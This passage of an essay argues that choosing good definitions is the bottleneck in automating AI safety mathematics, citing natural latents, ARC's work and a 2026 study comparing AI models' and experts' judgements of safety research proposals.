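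But a computer can't check whether a theorem is about the right thing. The proof about natural latents is correct whether or not trained networks contain any. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and several of the programs have struggled with it. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and Wentworth and Lorell changed their redundancy condition after a weaker one proved unsatisfactory. If definitions are the bottleneck, faster proving could produce many correct but useless theorems.

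Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide some indirect evidence about this kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research in 92 cases where experienced researchers had clearly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. Each model's score was uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best score was not far from chance. The proposals were for experiments, and choosing a mathematical definition may be easier or harder.

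Human experts are not a very reliable standard either. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and the higher figure comes from cases selected for confidence and a clear difference in scores. This makes good judgement hard to teach to a model, because nothing equivalent to a proof checker exists to reward it. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics is a reason to take that seriously. For now, Resolution plans to rely on human researchers to choose the questions, and says it is not confident that automation will work in time.
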